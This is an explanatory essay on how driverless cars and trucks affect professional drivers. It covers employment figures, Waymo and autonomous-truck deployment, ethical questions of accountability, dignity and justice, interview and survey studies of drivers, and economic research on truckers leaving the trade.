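# Accountability, dignity and justice in automated driving: effects on the livelihoods of professional drivers

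## Driving jobs, driverless vehicles and the ethical questions

Automated driving uses sensors and software to steer, brake and accelerate a vehicle in place of a person. In the most advanced commercial vehicles, the driver's seat is empty. Robotaxis, which are driverless cars that carry paying passengers, now run in more than a dozen American cities and a number of Chinese ones, and a few companies are putting driverless trucks on the highway. Much of the commercial appeal is that companies do not have to pay drivers. People who drive for a living therefore stand to lose work, pay or, in some cities, the value of a licence they bought. The ethical debate is about what these drivers are owed, whether they are consulted, and who is accountable when a driverless vehicle hurts someone.

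### Who drives for a living

The most quoted American count comes from the US Commerce Department's *The Employment Impact of Autonomous Vehicles*, which reported that in 2015, 15.5 million workers, about one in nine, were in occupations that automated vehicles could affect. People often misread this as a count of jobs at risk. The department wrote that the effects would come "to varying degrees", and the differences are large.

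The department counted 3.8 million "motor vehicle operators", such as truckers, bus drivers and taxi drivers, for whom moving passengers or goods is a primary activity. The remaining 11.7 million were "other on-the-job drivers", such as plumbers, home care aides and police officers, who drive to reach a job or deliver a service. A self-driving van would give a plumber an hour to call customers, while the same equipment in a long-haul truck would do most of the work the trucker is paid for. The number of people whose livelihoods automated driving could threaten is therefore closer to 4 million than 15 million, and even that is a rough figure, since truckers also secure loads, inspect brakes and deal with people at the loading dock.

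More recent figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, for the mid-2020s, show a little over two million heavy-truck drivers, about another million light delivery truck drivers, about half a million bus drivers (most of them on school routes) and a few hundred thousand taxi, shuttle and chauffeur drivers. Ride-hail drivers, who find passengers through apps such as Uber or Lyft, barely appear because nearly all of them are self-employed, and the bureau's main occupational survey goes to employers and leaves out the self-employed. Probably more than a million Americans drive for one of the apps at some point in a year. Many drive only a few hours a week, though, and many use both apps, so any single number mixes people who rely on this income with people supplementing another wage. This gap in the statistics matters because robotaxis compete most directly with ride-hail drivers.

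### What Level 4 means

SAE International, an engineers' standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but a person must watch the road constantly. At Level 3, the person may look away but must take over when an alert sounds. At Level 4, the vehicle does all the driving within set places and conditions, and if something fails, it must reach a safe stop without help from anyone on board. A Level 5 vehicle would do the same on any road a human could manage, but nobody offers one.

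The step from Level 3 to Level 4 automation matters most for drivers' livelihoods because it lets a haulage firm run trucks with nobody in the cab. At Level 3, the firm still has to pay a person to be in every truck.

Engineers call the places and conditions in which a driverless vehicle is designed to operate its operational design domain. It might cover a mapped part of a city, certain types of road and any weather except snow, and it can shrink as well as grow. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, and runs the largest American robotaxi service, began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) recounts that incidents around construction zones led to a restriction in May 2026, and that Waymo brought freeway rides back gradually from late July. On 11 November, the California Department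 of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from freeways again, after several had driven into an active construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were slowing the traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. According to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, it had been offering them in five of its 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

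Waymo competes with ride-hail drivers only within its vehicles' operating domain. For drivers whose best fares are long freeway trips, Waymo's competing service was much slower in the second half of November than in the first week, and it will be faster again once the company satisfies the regulator.

The term "driverless" can be misleading, because people remain in the system. Waymo employs remote assistance staff, who advise its cars when they meet situations they cannot resolve. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses data from California's utilities regulator to report 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026. That is about four for every hundred rides, or roughly one every 200 miles. Handling these requests takes far fewer than one person per car.

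### How far the vehicles had spread by late 2026

Waymo was providing more than 500,000 rides a week in November 2026, up from 400,000 in February and an average of under 300,000 in 2025, when it provided 15 million in total. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, counts 15 American cities with service and another 15 that Waymo lists as next. Aguilar Prieto's figure of 13 is probably for operating areas, which can include more than one city. Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that service in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa opened to anyone with the app on 14 October.

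Waymo's rides are concentrated in California. According to Hubbard's figures, the company provided 1.53 million rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week. That is roughly seven in ten of its rides nationwide, though the state and national figures are two months apart. Ride-hail drivers in Los Angeles are therefore affected differently from those in Cleveland.

Waymo's fleet is still small. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reports about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. Half a million rides a week is roughly 125 per car, or 18 a day. At that rate, 20,000 cars would provide 2.5 million rides a week, but there is some reason to doubt they would keep it up. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's California mileage rose 18% while its rides fell 3%, and nearly half of all miles had no rider aboard. Hubbard offers several possible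 causes, including a fleet growing faster than demand, but the data don't show which of them apply. Money could also affect how fast the fleet grows. Other Bets, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion that quarter on revenue of $372 million, and Waymo borrowed $5 billion in October to keep expanding. Drivers are competing with a service whose backers can accept losses for years, which few drivers can do.

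Other American operators are smaller. Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and began adding cars without one in January 2026. In China, the technology company Baidu had 400 robotaxis working in Wuhan with no staff on board by August 2024. Base fares there started as low as 4 yuan, compared with 18 yuan for an ordinary taxi.

Trucks are much further behind. Aurora, which began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in 2025, had covered 440,000 miles with its autonomous trucks by June 2026, according to Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*. Four or five long-haul truckers would cover that distance in a year, since each commonly drives about 100,000 miles. Companies plan to operate on a larger scale. Hirschbach Motor Lines, a freight carrier, has agreed to buy 500 trucks with Aurora's system.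 FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reports that Roush, which builds them, aimed to be producing 1,000 a year by the end of 2026. Aurora's rival Kodiak still planned in September to start driverless long-haul service by the end of the year. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reports that the company's safety case, the structured argument that the truck is safe enough to run, was 93% complete. Volvo and its partners launched a service in Texas in October, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026). In California, companies could only test their trucks. The state issued its first permits in August, days after the Teamsters union sued to overturn the rules behind them, according to Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*.

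At a thousand trucks a year, automation would take a very long time to replace more than two million heavy-truck drivers. The rate could rise, but even Paxton, who is hopeful about the sector, describes the early 2020s as a graveyard of self-driving truck ventures. Anyone who left trucking because of the 2016 forecasts would have left a trade that was still hiring ten years later.

### A wage, a supply of fares, an asset

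Drivers doing much the same work can lose quite different things, depending on the legal form the work takes.

When automation replaces an employed driver, such as a city bus driver or a trucker on a carrier's payroll, the driver loses wages, seniority and often health insurance and pension contributions. The job ends on a specific date, and institutions exist to deal with the loss. Unemployment insurance pays for a limited time, and a union, if there is one, can bargain over notice and retraining.

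A ride-hail driver is usually an independent contractor and has no job to lose in the usual sense. Instead, as robotaxis take some of the trade, the driver gets fewer requests, waits longer between them and perhaps earns less per trip, while the fixed costs of the car stay the same. Suppose a driver takes in $1,500 a week, pays $400 for the car loan and insurance, and spends $200 on fuel, leaving $900. If fares and driving both fall by 20%, takings drop to $1,200 and fuel to $160, leaving $640, which is a 29% fall in income. Because nobody has dismissed the driver, in most places no benefit is due. It is also nearly impossible for an individual driver to prove that robotaxis caused the drop, rather than a slow month or more drivers on the app.

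Licence owners face a third risk, a fall in the value of the licence itself. Many cities limit the number of taxis by issuing a fixed number of licences, called medallions in New York, which owners can often sell. The price reflects the extra income buyers expect a licence to bring. If a licence adds $10,000 a year to what its owner could earn without it, a buyer who wants a 10% return and expects the advantage to last indefinitely will pay $100,000. If buyers come to believe that robotaxis will end the advantage in five years, they will pay only about $37,900, the value of five annual payments of $10,000 discounted at 10%. The owner loses over $60,000 before robotaxis carry any passengers, and still owes whatever remains of any loan used to buy the licence.

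The categories overlap. Some truckers own their truck and contract with a carrier, so they carry a contractor's risk plus a large loan, although a truck, unlike a licence, can still be sold to someone in another line of work. Some taxi drivers rent a licence by the week from an owner. When the licence's price collapses, they lose nothing directly and might even pay less rent, but the fares that were supposed to cover the rent go elsewhere. A remedy that helps one group can therefore fail another. Severance pay would not help contractors, for example, and buying back licences would compensate the owners rather than the drivers who rent from them.

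### Accountability, dignity and justice

*Accountability* is about who answers for harm. In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her some 20 feet while pulling over. A human driver could be sought for the first impact, but the robotaxi had no driver, so responsibility for the dragging could fall only on the company, its engineers, its managers or possibly its remote staff. Answering for harm can mean explaining what happened, paying for it or accepting punishment. A company can do the first two, if it is willing or a court makes it. Cruise appears to have withheld details of the crash from regulators, who stopped its driverless operations in the state. Punishment is harder, because criminal law mostly looks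 for a person who knew, or should have known, what they were doing. Professional drivers can lose their licence, and sometimes their liberty, for harm they cause at work, and they may reasonably ask whether anyone will be held accountable in the same way for the vehicles that replace them.

*Dignity* concerns whether others respect drivers' work and voice. Imagine a bus company that asks a driver with twenty years on a route to ride along with the new automated bus for six months and correct its mistakes. When the bus no longer needs correcting, the company gives the driver a week's notice and generous severance. The money may be entirely fair, but it still seems wrong to use a person's skill to end their work without ever treating them as someone with a say in it.

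A sceptic can reply that dignity is a vague word, and that much driving is work people are glad to escape. Paxton points to the long hours and hard conditions that make truckers difficult to recruit. That is a fair point about the job, but it doesn't settle how the driver on the bus should have been treated. Whether a driver wants to leave also depends on what they would do instead.

*Justice* has two parts, and one can be present without the other. Distributive justice is fairness in how gains and losses are shared. The gains from robotaxis could be large. In Waymo's own comparison, covering more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. The drivers who lose income are easier to identify than the people who avoid injury. Suppose a million riders in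 a city each save $50 a year, or $50 million in total, while 2,000 drivers each lose $15,000, or $30 million in total. By the Kaldor-Hicks test, a standard one in economics, the change is an improvement because the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. The test does not require them to do so, and people disagree about whether they should. A defender of robotaxis can point out that nobody compensated the owners of video-rental shops when streaming arrived, and ask why drivers should be treated differently. The better answers rest on something specific to this case, such as that the city sold the licences itself, or that driverless cars need public permission to use the road and the public may attach conditions to it.

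Procedural justice is fairness in how decisions are made, including whether the people affected get a hearing. If the same city approves robotaxis at a meeting that no driver knew about, the procedure is unfair even if the outcome is good. A fair procedure does not guarantee a fair split, either. The council could hold a dozen hearings, listen to every driver who came, and still leave drivers with the whole $30 million loss. It could also approve a generous fund without consulting any drivers, and pay it to licence owners because nobody at the meeting mentioned the drivers who rent.

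## What drivers say: interviews in North Carolina

To treat drivers fairly, a council has to know what they think, but in the late 2010s few researchers had asked them. Most researchers studying driverless vehicles and jobs interviewed officials, engineers and academics. *Moral and Social Ramifications of Autonomous Vehicles* (Dubljević, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2021) compared five claims from one of these expert studies with the views of nine paid drivers.

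### Nine drivers and five claims

The researchers, most of them at North Carolina State University, recruited nine drivers with flyers and gave each a $60 gift card. Three men and one woman drove trucks. The other five, all men, drove for Uber or Lyft, and most were students supplementing their income. All nine had at least two years of paid driving experience. The interviews took place between December 2019 and March 2020 and lasted 30 to 70 minutes. Interviewers had ten scripted questions but could follow up on anything interesting. They asked about split-second decisions on the road, whether self-driving technology is fair, how soon it might arrive and whether the driver liked the job.

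*Moral and social ramifications of autonomous vehicles* (Dubljević, Douglas and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the study, adds that willing drivers were hard to find. The researchers told drivers that the interview was about moral judgments while driving, but withheld part of its purpose. That probably helped, since drivers would not have prepared what to say about automation.

The five claims came from *The Potential Implications of Autonomous Vehicles in and around the Workplace* (Pettigrew, Fritschi and Norman, 2018), which was based on interviews with 43 people, 33 of them in Australia. The interviewees worked in government, trade unions, law, insurance, universities and the vehicle and technology industries. Dubljević and colleagues, who call these interviewees experts, judged each claim by what the drivers said.

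| Claim from the expert interviews | Verdict | What the nine drivers said |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless vehicles will inevitably have a large effect on transport | Confirmed | All agreed except one trucker, who hoped it would never happen |
| Employers should be straightforward with drivers about changes and options | Confirmed | All agreed, the truckers more strongly |
| Retraining is manageable because drivers have a decade or more of warning | Neither | Two of the four truckers agreed; the Uber and Lyft drivers cared less, since driving was a side income |
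| Government, business and drivers share responsibility for responding | Neither | No clear pattern |
| Where driving jobs are "unsatisfying and potentially unhealthy", ending them could be good if other work is available | Disconfirmed | All said that driving was positive for them |

"Confirmed" here means only that the nine drivers agreed. Their agreement cannot show that anything is inevitable, and drivers are not obviously better than experts at forecasting technology. Almost all of the drivers thought widespread automation was at least ten years away. David, one of the truckers (the names are pseudonyms), guessed 10 to 15 years for places like Texas. Aurora's driverless trucks were running in Texas five years later, but there were so few that he could still be right about the industry as a whole.

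The claim about retraining depends heavily on that lead time. In 2018, Pettigrew's interviewees expected it to be about a decade, but California's regulator approved paid driverless rides across San Francisco in 2023, which gave the city's taxi and ride-hail drivers roughly half that. Pettigrew and colleagues expected automation to create jobs that combine technical and operational knowledge, but thought these would be unlikely to suit retrained drivers.

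### Is driving a bad job?

The claim Dubljević and colleagues consider disconfirmed matters most for what drivers are owed, because if driving is miserable work, city officials might reasonably be less troubled about ending it.

Pettigrew's team reported that some interviewees thought losing driving jobs would be a good thing, as long as drivers could find other employment. One interviewee called truck driving one of the worst jobs on the planet. Another mentioned sleep apnoea and obesity among truckers, and complained that the industry treats them badly and does not support them enough.

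The nine drivers saw their work quite differently from the experts. The truckers talked about the joy of driving, while the Uber and Lyft drivers valued the money and, in some cases, the conversation. But "disconfirmed" is too strong a word. The claim is conditional, and a driver who enjoys the work shows only that the condition doesn't apply to him. Ending the job might still be good for someone who hates it. None of the ten scripted questions covered how drivers would feel about losing the job if a comparable one were waiting. Allen, a student who drove for Uber, came close to agreeing with the experts. He called it a great college job, but said that doing it full-time in your thirties would be "an unimaginable hell".

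The sample of nine is also small. If 28% of all drivers disliked their work, nine chosen at random would all like it about one time in twenty. The trucking sample is four, and even if half of all truckers disliked the job, four chosen at random would all like it one time in sixteen. Dubljević and colleagues defend their sample by pointing out that six interviews usually bring out about 80% of the themes in a subject. That is a good reason to think they heard most kinds of concern that drivers have, but it doesn't show how common each concern is.

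The nine drivers also volunteered, and the two-year minimum excluded anyone who tried driving and quickly gave it up, so they were not a random sample. Suppose that of 100 new drivers, 50 like the work and 50 dislike it. If 10 of those who like it and 40 of those who dislike it quit within two years, 40 of the 50 who remain will like their job. In *Identifying alternative occupations for truck drivers displaced due to autonomous vehicles*, Van Fossen, Chang and colleagues expect a similar pattern in trucking, since people are more likely to stay in jobs that suit them.

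This bias probably makes the interviews too positive as a picture of driving work in general. It matters less for judging the harm from automation, because the drivers who stayed are the ones who will lose the work when automation arrives. If most of them like the job, their loss is real, whatever those who left thought of it.

Some drivers who stay in the job are unhappy with it. Morton, Richards and colleagues, in *Questioning the social and ethical implications of autonomous vehicle technologies*, interviewed eight professional drivers in Britain, where hauliers had already been using driver-assistance systems for three years. According to the journal version by Dubljević and colleagues, these drivers described their job as "boring, deskilled, undervalued and unappreciated". Eight British drivers and nine American ones are too few to show what drivers in general think, but the British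 interviews do show that not all working drivers reject the experts' description.

Comments on the online forum r/Truckers come from more people than the interviews do, but it is less certain who those people are. For *Perceptions of Trucking Automation*, Orii, Tosca and colleagues (2021) collected 2,952 comments from discussions of automation there between February 2017 and March 2021. They removed irrelevant comments and those that their two coders classified differently, leaving 1,027. Only 3% expressed a positive view of automation, but the rest were not all hostile, since many were about timing or technical obstacles. Some 29% dealt with jobs, and in the largest group of these (42%), commenters argued that trucking would always need people. In a handful of comments, people agreed with the experts. One commenter thought that nobody should have to spend 80 hours a week driving "a giant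 machine". Anyone can post on the forum, and Orii and colleagues warn that it does not represent truckers in general.

Van Fossen and colleagues studied how drivers feel about other jobs, which the North Carolina interviews left out. They surveyed 202 long-distance truckers about six jobs, including freight agent, electronics repairer and bus or truck mechanic. On a five-point scale, average interest was 3.8 for the jobs that most resembled trucking in skills, values and interests, and 3.6 for those that resembled it less. So truckers can like trucking and still be fairly open to doing something else. However, expressing interest in a paid online survey doesn't commit anyone to changing jobs, and the researchers had no comparable rating for trucking itself. Interest also doesn't mean that a mechanic's job would be available near home at similar pay.

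### What drivers lose besides pay

Even if the experts are right, and a particular driver's job is dull, lonely and bad for the heart, taking it away might still wrong the driver. The argument for this starts from what work can give people besides money, such as a skill to be good at, company, some control over how they do a task, and the knowledge that somebody depends on them.

The drivers mentioned most of these. Charley, who drove for Lyft, thought passengers would miss someone who could "at least try to put on a friendly face". Others pointed out that a driver can step in, or call the police, when one passenger threatens another. Christina, the only woman among the nine, described losing part of this while keeping her job. She used to be able to go into the warehouse and check that her trailer was loaded the way she liked. Now robots load it, and she finds out at delivery that they put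 a slab in wrong or forgot something. Her pay may be the same, but she has lost control over how the load she has to deliver is packed.

Severance pay can replace wages for a while, but it does little to replace what else the job provided, so a displaced driver can be worse off even with full compensation for lost income. People can suffer such a loss without being wronged, as is usually the case when they lose work because customers' tastes change. Whether a driver has a complaint depends on how other people caused the loss, including how much notice they gave, whether they listened, and whether they took the driver's own opinion of the work seriously.

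Even if trucking is a bad job, a trucker whose next option is equally tiring and pays $15,000 less loses a great deal. It also matters why the job is bad. Schuster, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Will Automated Vehicles Solve the Truck Driver Shortages?*, list irregular hours, long stretches away from home, unpaid waiting time, a legal exemption that lets employers avoid paying overtime, and poor treatment by shipping and receiving staff. Employers, customers and legislators could change much of that, so they can hardly use these conditions to argue that drivers lose nothing when the job disappears. The interviewee who told Pettigrew's team that the industry treats truckers badly gave a reason to treat them better, which is perhaps only incidentally a reason to replace them.

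This argument supports treating drivers decently while their jobs are ending and giving them real help in finding work that offers some of the same things. It doesn't justify preserving the jobs, since it applies equally to elevator operators and typists, and few people think that society should have preserved those occupations. The argument is also weaker where the job gives little besides pay. If the British drivers are right that their work has lost its skill, they have less to lose, and the full-time Uber driver whom Allen pitied might be glad of a chance to leave. Some drivers have probably talked themselves into liking work they can't easily leave, but people in every occupation do this, and it would be odd to discount only truckers' opinions for that reason.

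### Who makes the rules and who takes the blame

Dubljević and colleagues describe an overarching fear among the drivers that nobody would listen to them at any stage of policymaking. The published evidence for this is rather thin, consisting mainly of David's remark that it was "mind boggling" how people who had never been in a truck could get away with making the rules. He may have been thinking of trucking rules in general, since the truckers all complained about the recent requirement to log their hours electronically.

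The electronic logs are a good example of why drivers are worth consulting. They were meant to track working hours accurately, but Schuster and colleagues cite research indicating that they lowered drivers' pay and led some to drive more recklessly to deliver on time. A few conversations with truckers beforehand might have brought up that risk. Dubljević and colleagues want policymakers to seek out what drivers know, much as a politician holds a town hall before settling a budget, while still making the decisions themselves.

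Experts can overlook drivers without meaning to. For a companion study, *Toward a Rational and Ethical Sociotechnical System of Autonomous Vehicles*, Dubljevic, List and colleagues (2021) asked 19 experts to score 21 harms and benefits under four arrangements. Drivers' job losses appeared as an example of one of the 21. The experts gave the best overall rating to a system in which only regulated commercial fleets may own driverless vehicles. They may well be right about safety and oversight, but this arrangement also competes most directly with people who drive for a living, because a privately owned self-driving car mostly replaces its owner's unpaid driving.

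Residents of San Francisco also felt that nobody had consulted them. Nordhoff (2023), in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)*, analysed 325 comments that people sent to California's utilities regulator between February 2020 and August 2023 about paid rides in Cruise and Waymo cars. Most seem to have come from other road users, though some came from taxi drivers. Nordhoff's software assigned a sentence to a theme if it contained at least two of the theme's keywords. Of 2,283 sentences, it assigned 25 to a lack of public engagement, 19 to unemployment among drivers and 16 to liability, compared with 76 to dangerous encounters on the road. These counts are unreliable, because the software found no sentences about illegal driving even though Nordhoff quotes residents who complained about it.

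In their comments to the regulator, several residents called themselves guinea pigs and said they had never consented to the tests. One objected that moving drivers into call centres would make them less visible and easier to exploit. The regulator approved the paid service anyway. That may have been the right decision, but drivers elsewhere could fairly conclude that commenting gives them little influence.

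Ride-hail drivers have more reason to ask to be heard now than in 2020, when the students in the study mostly saw automation as a problem for other people. Apart from a survey of taxi drivers in South Korea, recent evidence of what drivers think is mostly informal. The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay* includes an online poll of the blog's driver audience. It drew more than 1,000 votes, and a third of voters said they were worried about their livelihoods. That is fewer than one might expect, but voters chose whether to take part, and many may live in cities without robotaxis. Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026) reports that drivers in Atlanta took their case to the city council in August. Their union says that members have had lower pay, fewer fares and longer waits since Waymo's service began there in June 2025.

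Drivers were also concerned about accountability. Christina asked who would answer for a driverless vehicle's mistakes, and Dan, who drove for a ride-hail app, worried about a malfunction that leaves nobody to blame. Some commenters on r/Truckers expected companies to keep a person in the cab so that there would be someone to hold liable when the truck killed people. One of them meant this as reassurance that the jobs were safe. This would be a bleak form of job security, but it is plausible, since prosecutors charged the safety operator after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

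### Behind the veil of ignorance

Dubljević and colleagues use the philosopher John Rawls's idea of the "original position" to explain why drivers' views should count. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls asks what rules people would choose for their society if they did not know who they would be in it. Behind this "veil of ignorance", people cannot favour truckers or shareholders, because they might turn out to be either. Dubljević and colleagues like this approach because it gives weight to equity and, as they put it, involves all the relevant stakeholders. They see their interviews as information for the people making the choice, especially at the later stages, when general principles become specific policies.

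In Rawls's original position, nobody knows whether they drive a truck, so nobody can speak up as a trucker. But Rawls lets people behind the veil know general facts about how society works, and more about their own society as they move from principles to a constitution and then to laws. What it is like to lose a driving job would be a relevant fact, and real drivers could supply it, much as witnesses do. The case for hearing them in an actual council chamber needs a further premise, perhaps that citizens are entitled to a say in rules that govern their work.

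Rawls thought people behind the veil would secure equal basic liberties and fair opportunities, and would then accept inequalities only if these most benefited the worst-off. This last condition, which he called the difference principle, may not protect driving jobs. In a much simplified city, suppose drivers earn $35,000 a year and disabled residents, who depend on paid rides, live on $15,000. Robotaxis would cut drivers' earnings to $25,000. They would also make rides cheaper, which is worth $1,000 a year to the disabled residents. The principle favours allowing robotaxis, because the worst-off would then have $16,000 instead of $15,000. It does not require compensation for the drivers, who would still be better off than the residents.

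The answer changes if drivers' earnings fall to $12,000, because drivers are then the worst-off group. A ban would be better than doing nothing, since it would keep everyone at $15,000 or above. Allowing robotaxis and taxing the companies and richer riders enough to bring drivers up to $16,000 would be better still. The result depends on how low people's incomes fall, not on what they did for a living. Rawls meant his principle for a society's main institutions over whole lifetimes, not for single transport decisions, so this is only an illustration. But it shows why his theory offers little support for preserving an occupation.

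However, Rawls counts the social conditions that allow people to respect themselves as well as income. He thought self-respect was perhaps the most important good, so the dignity argument has a place in his theory. Someone behind the veil might well dread being 55 with an adequate benefit and nothing useful to do. The natural remedy is access to decent work, which for a trucker might mean repairing trucks.

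A claim tied to one occupation would have to rest on a different part of Rawls's theory, legitimate expectations. When people plan around fair public rules and keep their side of the arrangement, they can claim what those rules entitle them to. A taxi driver who bought a licence from the city may have a claim of this kind, even if she is far from the worst-off. A long-haul trucker generally does not, because no government promised that freight would always need drivers.

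## Truck drivers who left before driverless trucks arrived

Truckers can also lose out before automation arrives. A 22-year-old who turns down a trucking job for fear of automation gives up a trucker's pay immediately, even if driverless trucks come twenty years late. Salman (2025), in *End of the Road?*, looked for such losses in licence records from California and New York. Salman's University of Washington doctoral dissertation in finance, *Essays in Household Finance* (2026), includes a revised version of the study with the same main results. Drivers had heard forecasts that could frighten them. For instance, Heavy Duty Trucking's *Self-Driving Trucks Could Put Best-Paying Jobs at Risk* (2018) covered a projection that self-driving trucks could replace as many as 294,000 jobs.

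### Licences and Facebook friends

The United States has no national register of commercial licences, so Salman obtained records from California and New York. The California records give the number of licences in force in each zip code every year from 2012 to June 2025. In 2024 there were about 28 million licences, of which about 550,000 were Class A, the class a driver needs for a tractor-trailer. The New York records cover every licence that was valid in June 2023. They include about 211,000 Class A licences that the state had issued since 2015, but they don't distinguish a new trucker's first licence from an experienced driver's renewal.

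Salman then used Waymo's published maps to list the 136 zip codes in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin where the public could ride in its robotaxis at some point between 2017 and 2024. It is hard to tell whether the robotaxis led people there to give up trucking, because Waymo chose where to operate. It may have preferred neighbourhoods that were getting richer, and truckers may have been leaving those anyway because of the rent.

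New York had no robotaxi service in those years, but many New Yorkers had friends in places that did. Meta publishes an index of how likely Facebook users in any two zip codes are to be friends. Salman used it to calculate each New York zip code's "friend exposure", the share of its social ties that led to places where Waymo was running. For example, two Queens neighbourhoods might have similar incomes, but one might have more ties to San Francisco. When Waymo opened a public trial in San Francisco in August 2021, nothing would have changed on the streets of either neighbourhood, but people in the one with more ties would have been more likely to hear from a friend that the cars worked.

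Salman treats this as a natural experiment, in which events sort people into groups almost at random. The method works only if nothing else affecting trucking changed at the same time in the better-connected neighbourhoods. Salman compares zip codes within the same county and year, so that a slump in local freight would affect both groups, and adjusts for density, education, race and earnings.

### Fewer truckers

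In California, the Class A share of all licences fell by 0.6 to 1 percentage point in zip codes where Waymo arrived, compared with others in the same county. The average share is only 2.8%, so this is a drop of between a fifth and just over a third. That seems too large for fear of automation alone to explain, because a California commercial licence usually lasts five years and only about a fifth of holders face renewal each year. The records also go by home address, so a trucker who moves from San Francisco to Stockton and keeps driving counts as a loss to the old zip code. Rising rents could therefore produce much of the same pattern.

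The New York results are smaller and more credible. For each standard deviation of extra friend exposure (a measure of how much zip codes typically differ), Class A licences fell by 0.23 percentage points as a share of licences issued, or about 9% of the average. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.06 to 0.40 percentage points. Among drivers aged 42 and under, the fall was 0.41 percentage points. Younger people have more working years at stake, though Salman points out that they may also see more about self-driving cars online.

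Holders of Class B licences, who mostly drive buses and local delivery trucks, showed no similar effect. Salman attributes this to their spending more of the day loading, inspecting the vehicle and dealing with customers, which self-driving technology does not do.

Many of the missing truckers probably never entered the trade. A driver who quits usually lets the licence run out, which can take up to eight years in New York, so Salman thinks a fall in licences over a short period mostly reflects fewer new drivers. Working drivers' stated plans fit this. Shoag, Strain and Veuger (2021), in *How Do Workers Perceive the Risks from Automation*, surveyed 123 truckers whom recruiters had approached at truck stops in Oklahoma, Louisiana and Texas. About 44% were worried about driverless vehicles, but the most worried were the most likely to plan further investment in trucking, such as buying their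 own truck or adding a qualification to their licence. They may have been trying to outlast other drivers. The sample is small, and most of the 1,237 drivers whom recruiters stopped did not complete the survey.

Something similar happened when motor trucks threatened teamsters, the men who drove teams of horses. In *Obsolescence Rents*, Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues (2024) followed them through census records. Between 1910 and 1920, it became increasingly clear that trucks were coming, but horses still did much of the local haulage. Men who were 20 at the start of that decade were only about two-thirds as likely to become teamsters as men of the same age ten years earlier. The oldest men became more likely to take up the work, perhaps because they expected to retire before trucks took over. The number of teamsters fell by 17% in that decade and by half in the next. Cavounidis and colleagues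 could not establish that fear of driverless trucks had already reduced the number of truckers today, but they found that the workforce was ageing quickly.

### The drivers who stayed

Salman used the American Community Survey, a large national Census Bureau survey, to study drivers still in the job. A one-standard-deviation increase in friend exposure was associated with about 1% more working time, or 12 minutes a week, and about 3% higher earnings. Salman suggests that drivers were saving in case they lost their jobs, and that employers had to pay more to fill jobs that now looked risky. The higher earnings could also reflect fewer beginners joining. Beginners usually earn less, so average pay would rise even if no one got a raise.

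Drivers in better-connected areas were also slightly less likely to have a mortgage. Among drivers who own their home, 68% have one, and the difference appears to be about a quarter of a percentage point, which is only marginally significant. Having less debt is sensible for someone whose income might stop, but it is a loss if the family gave up a house it wanted. Survey data on who has a mortgage don't show whether a family did that or paid off its loan early.

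The evidence on health comes from household purchase records. Salman studied 2,365 households whose head had a driving-related occupation and who recorded what they bought for use at home with scanners from NielsenIQ, a market research company. After August 2021, households with more ties to robotaxi areas spent $2.60 a month more on alcohol and tobacco than comparable households in the same county, a rise of 15%. Their total spending did not change detectably, and no other occupational group showed the increase.

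Salman takes this as a sign of anxiety, which earlier research links to both drinking and smoking. That is possible, but $2.60 is a small amount, about the price of two cans of beer. A household that drank more at home and less in bars would also look the same in the data. Only about half of the people in this occupational category drive for a living, since it also includes factory machine operators. Nobody asked these people whether they were anxious or examined their health, so this is only weak evidence of harm.

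### When it pays to leave

Salman describes the driver's choice with a simple formula. A driver stays in trucking as long as

w_i/(r + δ) ≥ w_j/r − c

Here w_i is a year's pay in trucking, w_j is a year's pay in another job, r is the interest rate and c is the cost of switching. Displacement risk, δ, is the driver's estimate of the chance that automation will end the occupation in a given year. Each side gives the value today of all future pay. An income of w a year that lasts forever is worth w/r, and a yearly risk of losing it lowers its value just as a higher interest rate would.

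Suppose a trucker earns $60,000 a year and could earn $45,000 elsewhere. The interest rate r is 5%, and switching costs $100,000 in retraining, months without pay and perhaps a loss on the sale of a truck. The other job is worth $45,000/0.05, or $900,000, which leaves $800,000 after the switching cost. Trucking is worth $1.2 million without risk but only $800,000 when r + δ reaches 7.5%, so the trucker leaves once the risk δ exceeds 2.5% a year. Someone who has not yet become a trucker has no switching cost, so they compare trucking with the full $900,000 and stay away once δ exceeds about 1.7%.

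The pay gap in this example is close to the real one. The Economic Policy Institute's *Black and Hispanic men could face disproportionate job loss* put truckers' weekly earnings 28.9% above those of other workers with a high-school education, although more than half of the difference came from longer hours.

However, the formula overestimates how readily people leave. A risk of 2.5% a year means an average wait of 40 years, and few truckers would quit over something they expected to be that far off. David, the North Carolina trucker who guessed that automation was 10 to 15 years away, was still driving even though his guess implied a risk of 7% to 10% a year.

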